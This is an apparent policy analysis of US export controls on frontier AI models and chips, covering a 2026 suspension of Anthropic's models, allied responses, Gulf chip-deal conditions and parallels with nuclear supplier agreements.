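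### The cut-off of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice", the company needed a licence to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and it faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but left its other models running.

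Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass some of Fable's safeguards. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no details and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

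The order's legal basis was new because the Commerce Department had never before treated a model itself as a controlled item, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order also contradicted the department's long-standing view that remote use is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. In July the head of BIS told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State Department therefore can't guarantee allies access to models any more than to chips.

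Access came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody |
| 26 June | Nobody | Listed US organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Listed US organisations, with foreign partners to follow |

A source told Reuters that the 26 June list included more than 100 companies and institutions. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, citing a new assessment of the risk of diversion.

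By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic had also made new commitments to the US government. No foreign government is known to have conceded anything, so the US government's visible gains from the cut-off came from an American company.

OpenAI restricted access to its new models without a formal order. At the US government's request, it released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The group reportedly had about 20 members (The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*). OpenAI objected to making this process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including partners abroad. The administration later lifted the restriction.

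### How the affected governments responded

Britain asked Trump for an exemption from the ban on Anthropic's AI. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, but Britain lost access to the model along with everyone else. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to lift the ban for all countries instead, and he did so for Fable.

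France looked for a substitute, and four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on models from Mistral, a French developer (Bergen and Nussbaum, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*). "We cannot rely on the goodwill of certain partners," Lecornu said. Officials had probably planned the tool before June, since governments rarely choose software that quickly. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day* (2026) called the order a further step towards making such cut-offs normal.

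The G7's "trusted partners" scheme would have exempted a limited number of participants from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), but the leaders left it undecided at their June summit. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the participants could be countries or companies. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, wanted close coordination with Washington and said the technology should be available to all countries.

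The immediate damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models were still available. The Next Web reported that British hospitals and financial firms had built the model into their work. Losing a model that a health service had used for a year would be much worse.

### Access since July

Mythos 5 did not return abroad as soon as the licence requirement ended. Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have it. The European Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received the model (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). That was more than three months after the original offer. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its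 release.

The EU had some legal leverage over Anthropic. From 2 August the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, and a spokesperson had warned that it would then obtain access to Mythos if necessary (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The Commission has not disclosed whether this hastened the agreement. Its power applies to Anthropic but not to the US government. If the Commission demanded a model that the US government had forbidden Anthropic to share, the company would have to disobey one of them or stop selling the model in Europe.

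Britain relies on voluntary cooperation, which proved easy to interrupt. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. An official explained, "Because they're American companies". The administration reversed the request about two weeks later, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

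Foreign governments can't look up the current rules. In August the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for releasing advanced models but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reports that even American companies do not know how to qualify as trusted partners for early access.

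### Agreements between laboratories and governments

Some governments have made their own agreements with AI companies. Britain signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. In the OpenAI memorandum, the two sides agreed to explore uses of AI in public services, investment in British data centres and the sharing of technical information with the AI Security Institute. Neither memorandum is legally binding, and neither guarantees Britain continued access to a model. The memoranda help establish contacts and start joint work, but Britain could not have enforced them against Anthropic in June 2026, let alone against the US government.

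In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in coordination with the US government. OpenAI offered to help partner countries build data centres and adapt ChatGPT to local needs, and expected them to invest in Stargate, its wider data-centre project, in return. The programme's projects include data centres in the UAE and Norway. A local data centre can keep a country's data under that country's law, but it doesn't guarantee continued access to the model, because OpenAI still controls the weights and the US government can still order the company to withdraw access.

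Anthropic's commitments to the US government are more specific. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, the company undertook to:

- give designated US agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government;
- set up dedicated research teams and reserve substantial computing power for government testing and research;
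- help develop a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic says the list partly records existing work, so Washington may not have won all of this through the cut-off. Bargaining theory would still predict the difference from the British memoranda, because the US government can stop Anthropic's sales everywhere, while Britain can offer it only one market and a respected testing institute.

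### Why dependence weakens a buyer

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party makes an investment that is worth much less outside a particular relationship, and the other party can then demand better terms. A government faces this problem if it builds its tax or health services around one company's model, because it has to rewrite and retest software and retrain staff before it can use another. TechRepublic's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* quotes a warning that British firms also face incompatible systems and fees for moving their data.

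Suppose an American model is worth 100 a year to a country, and the best alternative is worth 80 after subtracting its price. Supplying the model costs nothing extra, and the two sides split the surplus evenly. At first the surplus is 20, so the country pays 10 and keeps 90.

A year later, switching would cost the country 30. With three months' notice, it could prepare while the old model was still running, so its outside option would be 80 − 30 = 50. If the supplier could cut the country off without notice, it would also lose three months of service, worth 20, and its outside option would be only 50 − 20 = 30.

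| The country's position | Outside option | Price | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it builds anything | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Dependent, with three months' notice | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Dependent, without notice | 30 | 35 | 65 |
| Able to switch at once for 5 | 75 | 12.5 | 87.5 |

Without notice of withdrawal, a country would keep 90 + 65 = 155 over two years. It could get 160 by using the alternative in both years, so it should turn down the American model even though that model is better. With notice, it would keep 165, and the deal would go ahead.

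The supplier could also tempt the country with a discount. If it charged 5 in the first year and 35 in the second, it would earn 40, compared with 35 if it promised notice, and the country would be no better off than with the alternative. Buyers should therefore be careful about cheap introductory offers that don't protect them against a cut-off.

In the example, the supplier both controls access and receives what the buyer gives in exchange. In reality, a company sells the model, but the US government can cut off access and might want investment or stricter export controls in return for restoring it. No public evidence shows that it has made such a demand over models, but one is plausible because the draft chip rule of March 2026 would have linked access to investment.

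### Making access harder to withdraw

There is a good security reason for being able to withdraw a model. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. Attackers could do serious damage within hours, and switching off the model might be the fastest defence. The National reported that Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, defended American caution over releases as a way to protect partners from attack.

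The June jailbreak was a weaker case. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one working attack. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but US government testers agreed that its safeguards were very strong, even before the new filter. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that excluding allies and their safety institutes weakens the shared evidence they would all need in a crisis.

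A jailbreak is also a poor reason to cut off only foreigners, because American criminals can use it too. Washington could promise that any safety recall would apply to every user. It would keep its emergency power but lose most of its leverage, because it could no longer cut off an ally without cutting off American companies too. Everyone lost access to Fable, and everyone regained it within three weeks. Mythos 5 came back for American organisations first, although it was also the more dangerous version. But Washington could not use a universal recall against a foreign user it had good reason to distrust, so it would still need a way to exclude individual users.

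Notice periods would give customers time to switch. A company can write a notice period into its contracts, but an export order overrides those contracts, so the US government would have to promise the notice. It would want an exception for emergencies, and it could describe almost any cut-off as an emergency. A compromise might let it suspend access immediately for two weeks and then require it to show its evidence to the affected government. US officials might resist if sharing the evidence would reveal an intelligence source.

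*Local hosting* would put the weights on servers in the buyer's country. With *escrow*, a third party would hold the weights and release them if the supplier cut off access without an agreed reason. Both would make access harder to withdraw, as it is with a chip that has already been delivered. But every copy is another target for thieves, and no one can recall stolen weights. The developer would also find it harder to monitor misuse. The buyer's country would need enough chips to run the model, and its copy would soon be out of date.

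Encryption could reduce the risk of theft. The developer could install encrypted weights that run only with a key it renews regularly. If it renewed the key daily, it could still cut the country off overnight. A key that lasted six months would work like a notice period that Washington could not shorten, provided nobody broke the encryption. Washington would also be unable to stop dangerous misuse during those six months.

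*Several suppliers* are easier to arrange because a government needs no one's permission. In the last row of the table, a country that has already adapted its systems to a second model can switch at a cost of 5 and keeps 87.5 instead of 65. It gains if maintaining the second system costs less than 22.5 a year. Two American suppliers would protect it from a dispute with one company but not from the US government, which restricted Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. A French, Canadian or open-weight model gives better protection but is usually of somewhat lower quality.

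Washington could publish a common rule for models, with *guaranteed tiers* that set out which classes of country or organisation may use which kinds of model and what they must do to qualify. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect allies to lobby for tiered access if restrictions tighten, especially for their government agencies. Allies in the same tier would no longer have to compete for exemptions. But Washington would be slower to respond to a new danger, and countries in the lower tiers would be less able to defend themselves. A change in policy could also end the tiers, as happened to the Diffusion Rule's tiers for chips after four months.

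A *joint access agreement* would go further, because the members would refuse separate exemptions and Washington would have to treat them alike. For example, they could build one secure facility where their cyber agencies share a model. This would be cheaper than building 27 national ones and easier to guard. But if one member had a leak, all of them could lose access, so each would have to accept inspection by the rest. The agreement would also have to include the developers, because ENISA waited ten weeks for Mythos 5 after Washington stopped requiring a licence.

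## How negotiation shapes safety and security conditions

Countries that receive American chips or models usually have to accept conditions. A *security condition* aims to prevent theft, diversion or unauthorised use, for example by requiring guards at a data centre. A *safety condition* aims to limit harm from AI systems themselves by governing how developers test, train or deploy them. For example, a developer might promise to check, before releasing a new model, whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A country may need both kinds of condition, because guarding a data centre does not stop a developer from training a dangerous model there, and thieves can steal even a well-tested model.

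### Two earlier standards

The first detailed conditions for the Gulf came from a company deal. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42, and it needed American licences to ship equipment. The US government was not formally a party, but Just Security notes that senior officials publicly supported the deal and that the negotiations emphasised security commitments and verifiable progress. Washington required G42 to cut its ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to the think tank CEPA. According to the Carnegie Endowment, G42 reportedly sold its holdings in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment, but Microsoft still had to wait for licences and complained about the delay.

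CEPA says this deal inspired the Diffusion Rule, which set out security standards for data-centre operators that wanted more chips than the rule's limits allowed. The full text, in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, is far more specific than anything published about the Gulf deals. Among other things, an operator had to:

- have no windows in its server rooms, and either keep guards on patrol at all hours or install intrusion alarms with a 15-minute response;
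- get an outside assessor to certify its security every year;
- count the advanced chips at each site twice a year, including any it had lost, moved or resold;
- show that it did not depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies;
- limit how fast data could leave through any connection to an advanced model's weights, with extra protection if someone could extract the weights within six months;
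- prevent the use of its chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

No operator ever had to meet these standards.

### What the published terms cover

The table compares these two earlier standards with the Gulf arrangements. "Unpublished" means the governments or companies have not released the details, so the actual terms could be strict.

| | Microsoft and G42, 2024 (history) | Diffusion Rule standards, 2025 (history) | UAE framework, May 2025 | Approvals for Humain and G42, November 2025 | UAE rule, July 2026 | Qatar deal, November 2026 |
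|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Unpublished | Windowless server rooms; guards or alarms; yearly outside assessment | "Robust" standards, unpublished | Unpublished | None | Required; details unpublished |
| Remote access | Unpublished | Usage logs; limits on access to weights | For American and approved cloud companies | Reported limits on Chinese users in the UAE; otherwise unpublished | None in the rule itself | Required; details unpublished |
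| Customer checks | Unpublished | Continuing checks; bans on some military and abusive uses | Unpublished | Unpublished | Recipients and end users must be on an approved list | Required; details unpublished |
| Ownership | G42 had to cut Chinese ties | No Chinese control; most Chinese stakes reported | Most computing power owned and run by American companies | Unpublished | G42 and Core42 must become American or reapply | Up to two-thirds of chips for American-run data centres |
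| Reporting | Unpublished | Twice-yearly chip count for each site | Unpublished | Required; details unpublished | Ordinary export records | BIS monitors compliance; details unpublished |
| Testing of models | Unknown | None | None published | None published | None | None published |

None of the published terms of these arrangements covers the testing of AI models. The January 2026 rule on sales to China requires independent laboratories to test the chips, but only to confirm that they are no faster than the exporter has stated (Federal Register, 2026).

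The Diffusion Rule came closest to a safety condition. Operators needed BIS's permission to train the most advanced models outside a group of close allies. They could adapt an existing model there without permission if doing so took no more than 25 per cent of the computation used to train the original. These terms restricted where developers could train a model but did not require them to find out what it could do.

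Testing would matter in the Gulf because some buyers there will have enough chips to train leading models. The 100,000 chips for Qatar's national company could complete one of the largest 2025 training runs in about a month, if they were at least as fast as H100s and all in one cluster.

The Carnegie Endowment describes proposals by Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI for using US chip exports to spread safety and security standards. Countries buying the chips might have to report AI incidents, set up a national safety institute that works with those abroad, or make their companies follow the G7's Hiroshima Process commitments on advanced AI.

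### Why two parties may drop a condition worth keeping

Suppose a condition costs the buyer 5 and is worth 3 to the supplier. It is also worth 1 to each of four countries outside the negotiation, perhaps because it makes an accident that affects several countries less likely. The condition is worth 3 + 4 = 7 in total, so keeping it would produce a net gain of 2.

The two parties will nevertheless drop it, because together they would lose 5 and gain 3 by keeping it. If the supplier insisted, the buyer would want at least 5 in compensation, for instance through a lower price, but the supplier would pay no more than 3. This can happen even if neither side is careless or corrupt and both know about the benefit to the other four countries, because neither receives that benefit.

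The four countries could cover the gap of 2 by paying 0.50 each, and each would still be better off by 0.50. But each would prefer the others to pay, and they may not know that the condition is under discussion, because the governments negotiate in secret.

The result changes if the four absent countries are also buyers and all five negotiate together. Each country loses 5 by accepting the condition but gains 4 because the others accept it too, for a net loss of 1. The supplier gains 3 from each deal, so any compensation between 1 and 3 per country makes everyone better off, and the condition stays in the deals.

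Residents of the buyer's country are also absent from chip negotiations. The Diffusion Rule's ban on using chips for unlawful surveillance would mainly have protected them, but none of the published Gulf terms contains a similar ban.

If tight security in one country pushes smugglers into another, two parties may also agree on a security condition that does more harm than good overall.

If this argument is right, security conditions will survive more often than safety conditions, because Washington gets much of the benefit of keeping chips out of Chinese hands, while the benefits of model testing are spread around the world. The table fits that prediction, but there are other explanations. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made clear that the administration would abandon its predecessor's safety-centred approach, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Washington can also ask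 American developers directly for access to test their models, as it did with Anthropic in 2026, although that would not cover models that Gulf companies train themselves.

The Diffusion Rule is the best evidence that bilateral bargaining cannot fully explain the absence of testing requirements. An administration that cared about AI safety wrote the rule without negotiating its terms country by country, and it still contained no testing requirement. The administration probably thought of chip exports mainly as a security problem.

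### Have the parties traded conditions for investment?

Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department pressed the UAE to honour its investment pledges before approving the chips in November 2025. The department also imposed security and reporting requirements, so these approvals don't support the suspicion, common among critics of the Gulf deals, that Washington gave up security in return for money.

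The July 2026 rule is better evidence for the critics. Just Security points out that G42 can now buy chips without the security conditions that came with its earlier licences, although the unpublished 2025 framework may still impose some. G42 gained a great deal, yet Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions over China or Russia. The main reported promise was that G42 would become mostly American-owned.

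The UAE's help in the war against Iran explains its more lenient terms better than its investment pledge does. Qatar pledged at least $1.2 trillion, more than three times as much per resident as the UAE's $1.4 trillion, but still had to accept terms on physical security, remote access and customers. The payments between Emirati companies and the president's associates are another possible explanation, which the published terms neither confirm nor rule out.

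Bauerle Danzman argues that security commitments are hard to trade away once a government has written them into formal regulations, and that the administration has weakened the offices that would write and enforce them. The first claim needs qualifying, because the UAE's change of status was also made by formal regulation. The Federal Register text shows that BIS issued it with immediate effect and without first asking for public comments. A regulation makes a concession visible, which may deter some trades, but it doesn't stop an administration that is willing to concede openly.

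### Does one lenient deal lead to another?

In August 2026 Just Security predicted that Israel, Saudi Arabia and the other Gulf states would seek the same treatment as the UAE. They have reason to ask, but a neighbour's lenient deal does not directly improve a country's outside option. Saudi Arabia still gets no chips if it refuses to sign.

A lenient deal can also help the next buyer indirectly. It may reveal that Washington cares less about a condition than its negotiators claim, and it makes the condition a bigger competitive disadvantage for a rival host. If only Saudi data centres have to pay for outside assessments and wait for their customers to be approved, American cloud companies have another reason to build in Abu Dhabi.

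So far the UAE's terms have not spread. Qatar signed four months after the July rule, and the U.S. Department of Commerce described the deal's security requirements as "rigorous" and "like prior deals". Saudi Arabia still has no rule of its own. Qatar's opening demands are secret, so it may have asked for the Emirati terms and failed to get them. Five months is also a short time for a precedent to influence other deals, especially since other governments may be waiting to see whether G42 keeps its status after April 2027.

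Precedents can also make conditions stricter. The Microsoft deal imposed unusually tough terms on one Emirati company, and the Diffusion Rule then proposed similar terms for operators in most of the world. More recently, Commerce officials have used the Gulf deals as a model for their demands on South Korea. The supplier used the precedent in both cases, probably because it takes part in every negotiation and knows all the terms, while each buyer knows mainly its own.

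### When a tailored deal is stricter than a common rule

G42's removal of its Chinese equipment is the strongest case for tailored conditions. Washington could demand a costly change from one company with known links to Huawei, and G42 had a strong reason to agree because it wanted the partnership with Microsoft. A rule requiring every company in the world to replace its Chinese equipment before buying American chips would have met much more resistance.

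But the Diffusion Rule later included a similar requirement, which shows that a common rule doesn't have to be weak. The requirement applied only to operators that wanted to exceed the standard limits, which avoided most of the resistance. A small company could keep its Huawei equipment and buy fewer chips. The tailored deal served as a trial for this part of the common rule.

The July 2026 rule for the UAE requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies or apply again, another demand that would make little sense worldwide. The rule is stricter on ownership than the Diffusion Rule was, but has no terms on guards or reporting by data centres. A deal can therefore become stricter in one respect and more lenient in another, and outsiders cannot tell which matters more without the full terms.

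Tailoring terms to each buyer takes time, as Microsoft's complaints about its licences show. It also invites governments to compare their terms. An industry source told the Carnegie Endowment that country-specific chip allowances could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each government. Security conditions could be read the same way. A government may resent a demand for outside inspectors less if every other buyer has to accept them too.

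### Would multilateral talks produce weaker conditions?

If every participant has to agree to the same terms, the least willing one sets the limit. Suppose five governments would accept at most 1, 2, 4, 6 and 12 inspections a year. A unanimous agreement could require only one inspection of each government, or five in total. Separate deals could require up to 25, though probably not where each inspection would do the most good.

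The existing AI groupings seem to support this. Pax Silica's declaration has 26 signatories but no binding security terms, and the AI Opportunity Statement is just as vague about safety. However, the United States, the leading supplier, drafted or led both and did not want strict safety rules in either. The weak terms may therefore reflect US preferences more than the number of countries involved.

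The least willing government also matters less if the others can compensate it, or can proceed without it and deny it some benefit. In the earlier example, five buyers negotiating as a group keep a condition that they would lose if they negotiated separately. Collective terms should be compared with the terms that bilateral deals would actually produce, and so far those deals have produced none on model testing.

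A common rule does not always require multilateral talks. The United States wrote both the Diffusion Rule and the November 2026 remote-access rule alone. A dominant supplier can set one strict standard without every buyer's approval, as long as enough buyers still want the chips. The standard will then be only as strict as the supplier wants, and the supplier may care too little about harm to other countries.

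### Critics and defenders of the Gulf terms

Critics worry about both how Gulf governments will use the chips and who else will get access to them. The defence think tank RUSI warns in *Silicon Sandstorms* that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or military purposes. Inkstick, a publication on security and foreign policy, describes the UAE as one of the world's leading digital police states and criticises Trump for removing earlier controls. None of the security terms made public so far would do much to prevent domestic surveillance, because a government can monitor its own citizens without giving China chips or logins.

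Just Security adds that the July 2026 rule left Washington with less information and legal authority for protecting model weights in the UAE. It also points to the danger of military attack, which better locks and customer checks cannot reduce. Iranian missiles and drones have hit data centres in Bahrain and the UAE, and as of August 2026 Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. The choice of country can therefore matter more for physical security than the contract's conditions.

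Defenders reply that American involvement provides much of the protection. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the UAE's computing power, according to CEPA. This argument is reasonable because Washington can give orders to an American company without negotiating with Abu Dhabi. It is weaker for chips that G42 owns, and would also be weaker if the Emirati government seized the buildings. CEPA also doubts that BIS has enough staff and money to enforce whatever standards the contracts contain.

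Defenders also fear that strict terms will drive the Gulf towards China, and there is some evidence for this. ECFR's *Trump's AI thaw* reports that after the United States restricted chip sales to the region in 2023, Chinese companies offered the Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use. But China has had far less to offer in chips. Just Security reported in 2025 that the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips. Washington can therefore probably ask more of Gulf buyers on chip security than on how they use AI software.

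The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner welcomed the Gulf deals and the end of the Diffusion Rule, but wanted the remaining export controls to be simpler, stricter and easier to enforce. The two sides disagree partly about whether Washington should settle those controls before it signs a deal or can add them later. For chips, the critics' case for settling the controls first is stronger, because a buyer that already has the chips has less reason to accept new terms, though Washington could still make the next delivery depend on those terms.

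### Making conditions hold across deals

A *published minimum* would take some conditions out of the negotiations. The November 2026 rule does this for one kind of remote access. In August, Just Security warned that the UAE's new status had removed the licences and, with them, the limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The new rule restores much of that protection. BIS placed the control among its end-use restrictions, which apply to data centres "wherever located", and the UAE rule explicitly leaves such restrictions in force. Even G42's suppliers therefore need a licence if they know that the company will rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

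The control would be hard to avoid. According to Morrison Foerster, it counts computing power across linked data centres, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work among connected sites. It also applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The control exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

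A minimum on physical security or model testing could work in the same way, and the Diffusion Rule's standards could supply the text for physical security. The January 2026 rule for China only partly does this, because applicants must describe the buyer's physical security but BIS decides case by case whether it is good enough. In the earlier example, a mandatory condition would leave the buyer and supplier worse off by a combined 2 and the other four countries better off by 4. The buyer and supplier would still sign unless the deal was worth less than 2 to them without it. But the next administration can lower the minimum, as happened with the Diffusion Rule, unless Congress writes it into law.

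*Equal-treatment clauses*, which entitle each buyer to any looser terms that another receives, would increase what Washington loses by making a concession. Suppose three deals contain the same condition, worth 3 to Washington in each deal, and one buyer offers 4 to have it removed. Washington would accept without the clause, but with it would refuse, because it would lose 3 in each deal, or 9 in total.

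The clause becomes dangerous if Washington relaxes a condition anyway. If Saudi Arabia had held such a right in July 2026, it could have claimed the same exemption from licences as the UAE, and a reward to one wartime ally would have loosened controls across the region. A safer version would promise each host that its competitors will face conditions at least as strict as its own. That would address one of the main reasons to resist a costly condition, the fear of losing business to a laxer neighbour. Either version requires the governments to publish their terms, because a country can't claim equal treatment if it doesn't know what the others have agreed.

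If suppliers agreed on one standard, as nuclear exporters did in the 1970s, buyers could not choose the supplier with the weakest conditions. An agreement would add little for leading AI chips today, because the United States controls nearly all of them and can set a standard alone. It could become important if Huawei began to export in large numbers, but it would then need China's participation. A group of suppliers might still be useful before then, because it could include the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries supply essential parts of the chip industry and would share the benefits of model testing, so they could press for safety conditions that Washington and a Gulf buyer would leave out.

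A common standard is harder to apply to models than to chips. American, French and Chinese developers already compete for customers, so a government that finds one developer's conditions too strict can go to another. If it downloads an open-weight model, it may not have to accept any testing or security conditions. A standard for models would therefore need to include the developers of the best open-weight models, most of whom are Chinese, or apply only to the strongest closed models, for which buyers have no equally good substitute.

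## How nuclear suppliers combined bilateral terms with shared inspection

Since the 1950s, nuclear exporters have faced a problem that chip exporters now share. Most buyers want the technology for ordinary purposes, but a few might use it for weapons. Under the system the nuclear exporters settled on, each buyer negotiates its own agreement with the United States or another supplier, the suppliers share some conditions, and an international agency does the inspections.

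### Agreements, guidelines and inspectors

Enrichment and reprocessing are the most sensitive steps in the nuclear industry. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons, and the same machines can do both. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, which can then be used in a reactor or a bomb.

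American companies can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have a *123 agreement* with the United States, named after a section of the Atomic Energy Act. There are 26 such agreements, covering 50 countries (Foreign Service Journal, 2026). *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) lists nine criteria that an agreement with a country without nuclear weapons must meet. Among other things, the buyer must accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities, guard the material, and get American consent before enriching it, reprocessing it or passing it on. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement, the United States can demand back what it supplied. As with the Gulf chip announcements, the agreement doesn't itself permit any exports, and each one still needs a licence.

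The nine criteria are a published minimum, and the law makes it hard to go below them. An agreement that meets all nine takes effect after Congress has had 90 days of session to review it, unless Congress passes a law to block it. If the president exempts a country from a criterion, Congress must pass a law approving the agreement. The Gulf chip deals have no such minimum, and Congress does not vote on them.

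The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member countries including Russia and China, uses non-binding guidelines to try to keep buyers from shopping around for the laxest seller. After the exposure of secret Iranian and Libyan programmes in 2003 and 2004, the United States wanted the group to stop supplying enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it. The other members would not agree to this, according to *Parsing Trump's Decision to (Maybe) Give Uranium Enrichment to Saudi Arabia* (Nephew, 2026). In 2011 the group agreed that members should supply the technology only to countries that met certain conditions, including stronger inspections than those required by the treaty most buyers had signed.

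That treaty is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Ordinary inspections cover places where a country has declared nuclear material. Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s that a government could cheat at other sites. In 1997 the IAEA therefore finalised the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit places such as centrifuge factories and uranium mines, and follow up suspicions about undeclared sites. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, 144 countries had ratified such an agreement by 2026.

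### The UAE's pledge

In May 2009 the UAE signed a 123 agreement with the United States that was much stricter than the legal minimum. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009) contains the text and President Obama's message to Congress. Article 7 bans enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the UAE, which no earlier American partner had accepted in such an agreement. The UAE also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license any exports. Supporters came to call these terms the "gold standard".

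The ban was a smaller concession for the UAE than it might have been for others, because the government had already announced in 2008 that it would buy its fuel abroad. But it still risked looking foolish if a neighbour later got American reactors without giving up enrichment. Washington therefore confirmed, in the words of Obama's message, that its terms for the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gave any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons. The idea came from a 1981 agreement with Egypt.

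This is a real equal-treatment clause for a sensitive technology, but it gives the UAE limited protection. It covers only one region, so the UAE cannot use it to claim terms that Washington offers South Korea. If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE can ask to reopen its agreement, but under Article 14 any amendment needs both governments' consent. As with other most-favoured-nation clauses in complicated contracts, Washington can also argue that the neighbour's terms aren't better overall, for instance if the neighbour may enrich uranium only after a joint study and has to favour American suppliers.

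The clause gave the United States a reason not to make concessions to Saudi Arabia, because it might have to offer the same concessions to the UAE. For more than a decade, the United States held out for the gold standard in its talks with the Saudis. But Congress also wanted that standard, so the clause may have made little difference.

### What later partners accepted

| Partner | Enrichment | Inspections |
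|---|---|---|
| UAE, 2009 | Banned | Additional Protocol required before any American exports |
| South Korea, 2015 | Allowed below 20 per cent if a joint commission agrees; no American technology | Additional Protocol already in force |
| Saudi Arabia, signed 2026 | Up to 5 per cent if both governments agree after a two-year study; up to 20 per cent after another study | No Additional Protocol; extra inspections only at sites used for cooperation with the United States |

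The Saudi terms depart most from past practice because they could lead the United States to transfer enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, which it has never done. American companies might build and run a "black box" plant on Saudi soil without revealing the machines' design to the Saudis. The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study's conclusion is against such a plant, the Saudis could pursue enrichment by themselves or with another supplier after ten years. The public can't check this report because two side letters are confidential. If those letters contain important concessions, the UAE will also find it harder to work out what it could claim.

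The two governments wrote their own safeguards agreement in place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors will carry it out and can visit the covered sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. But the Arms Control Association found no right in the text to visit undeclared sites, where a secret weapons programme would probably be. The crown prince said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would quickly follow if Iran built a bomb.

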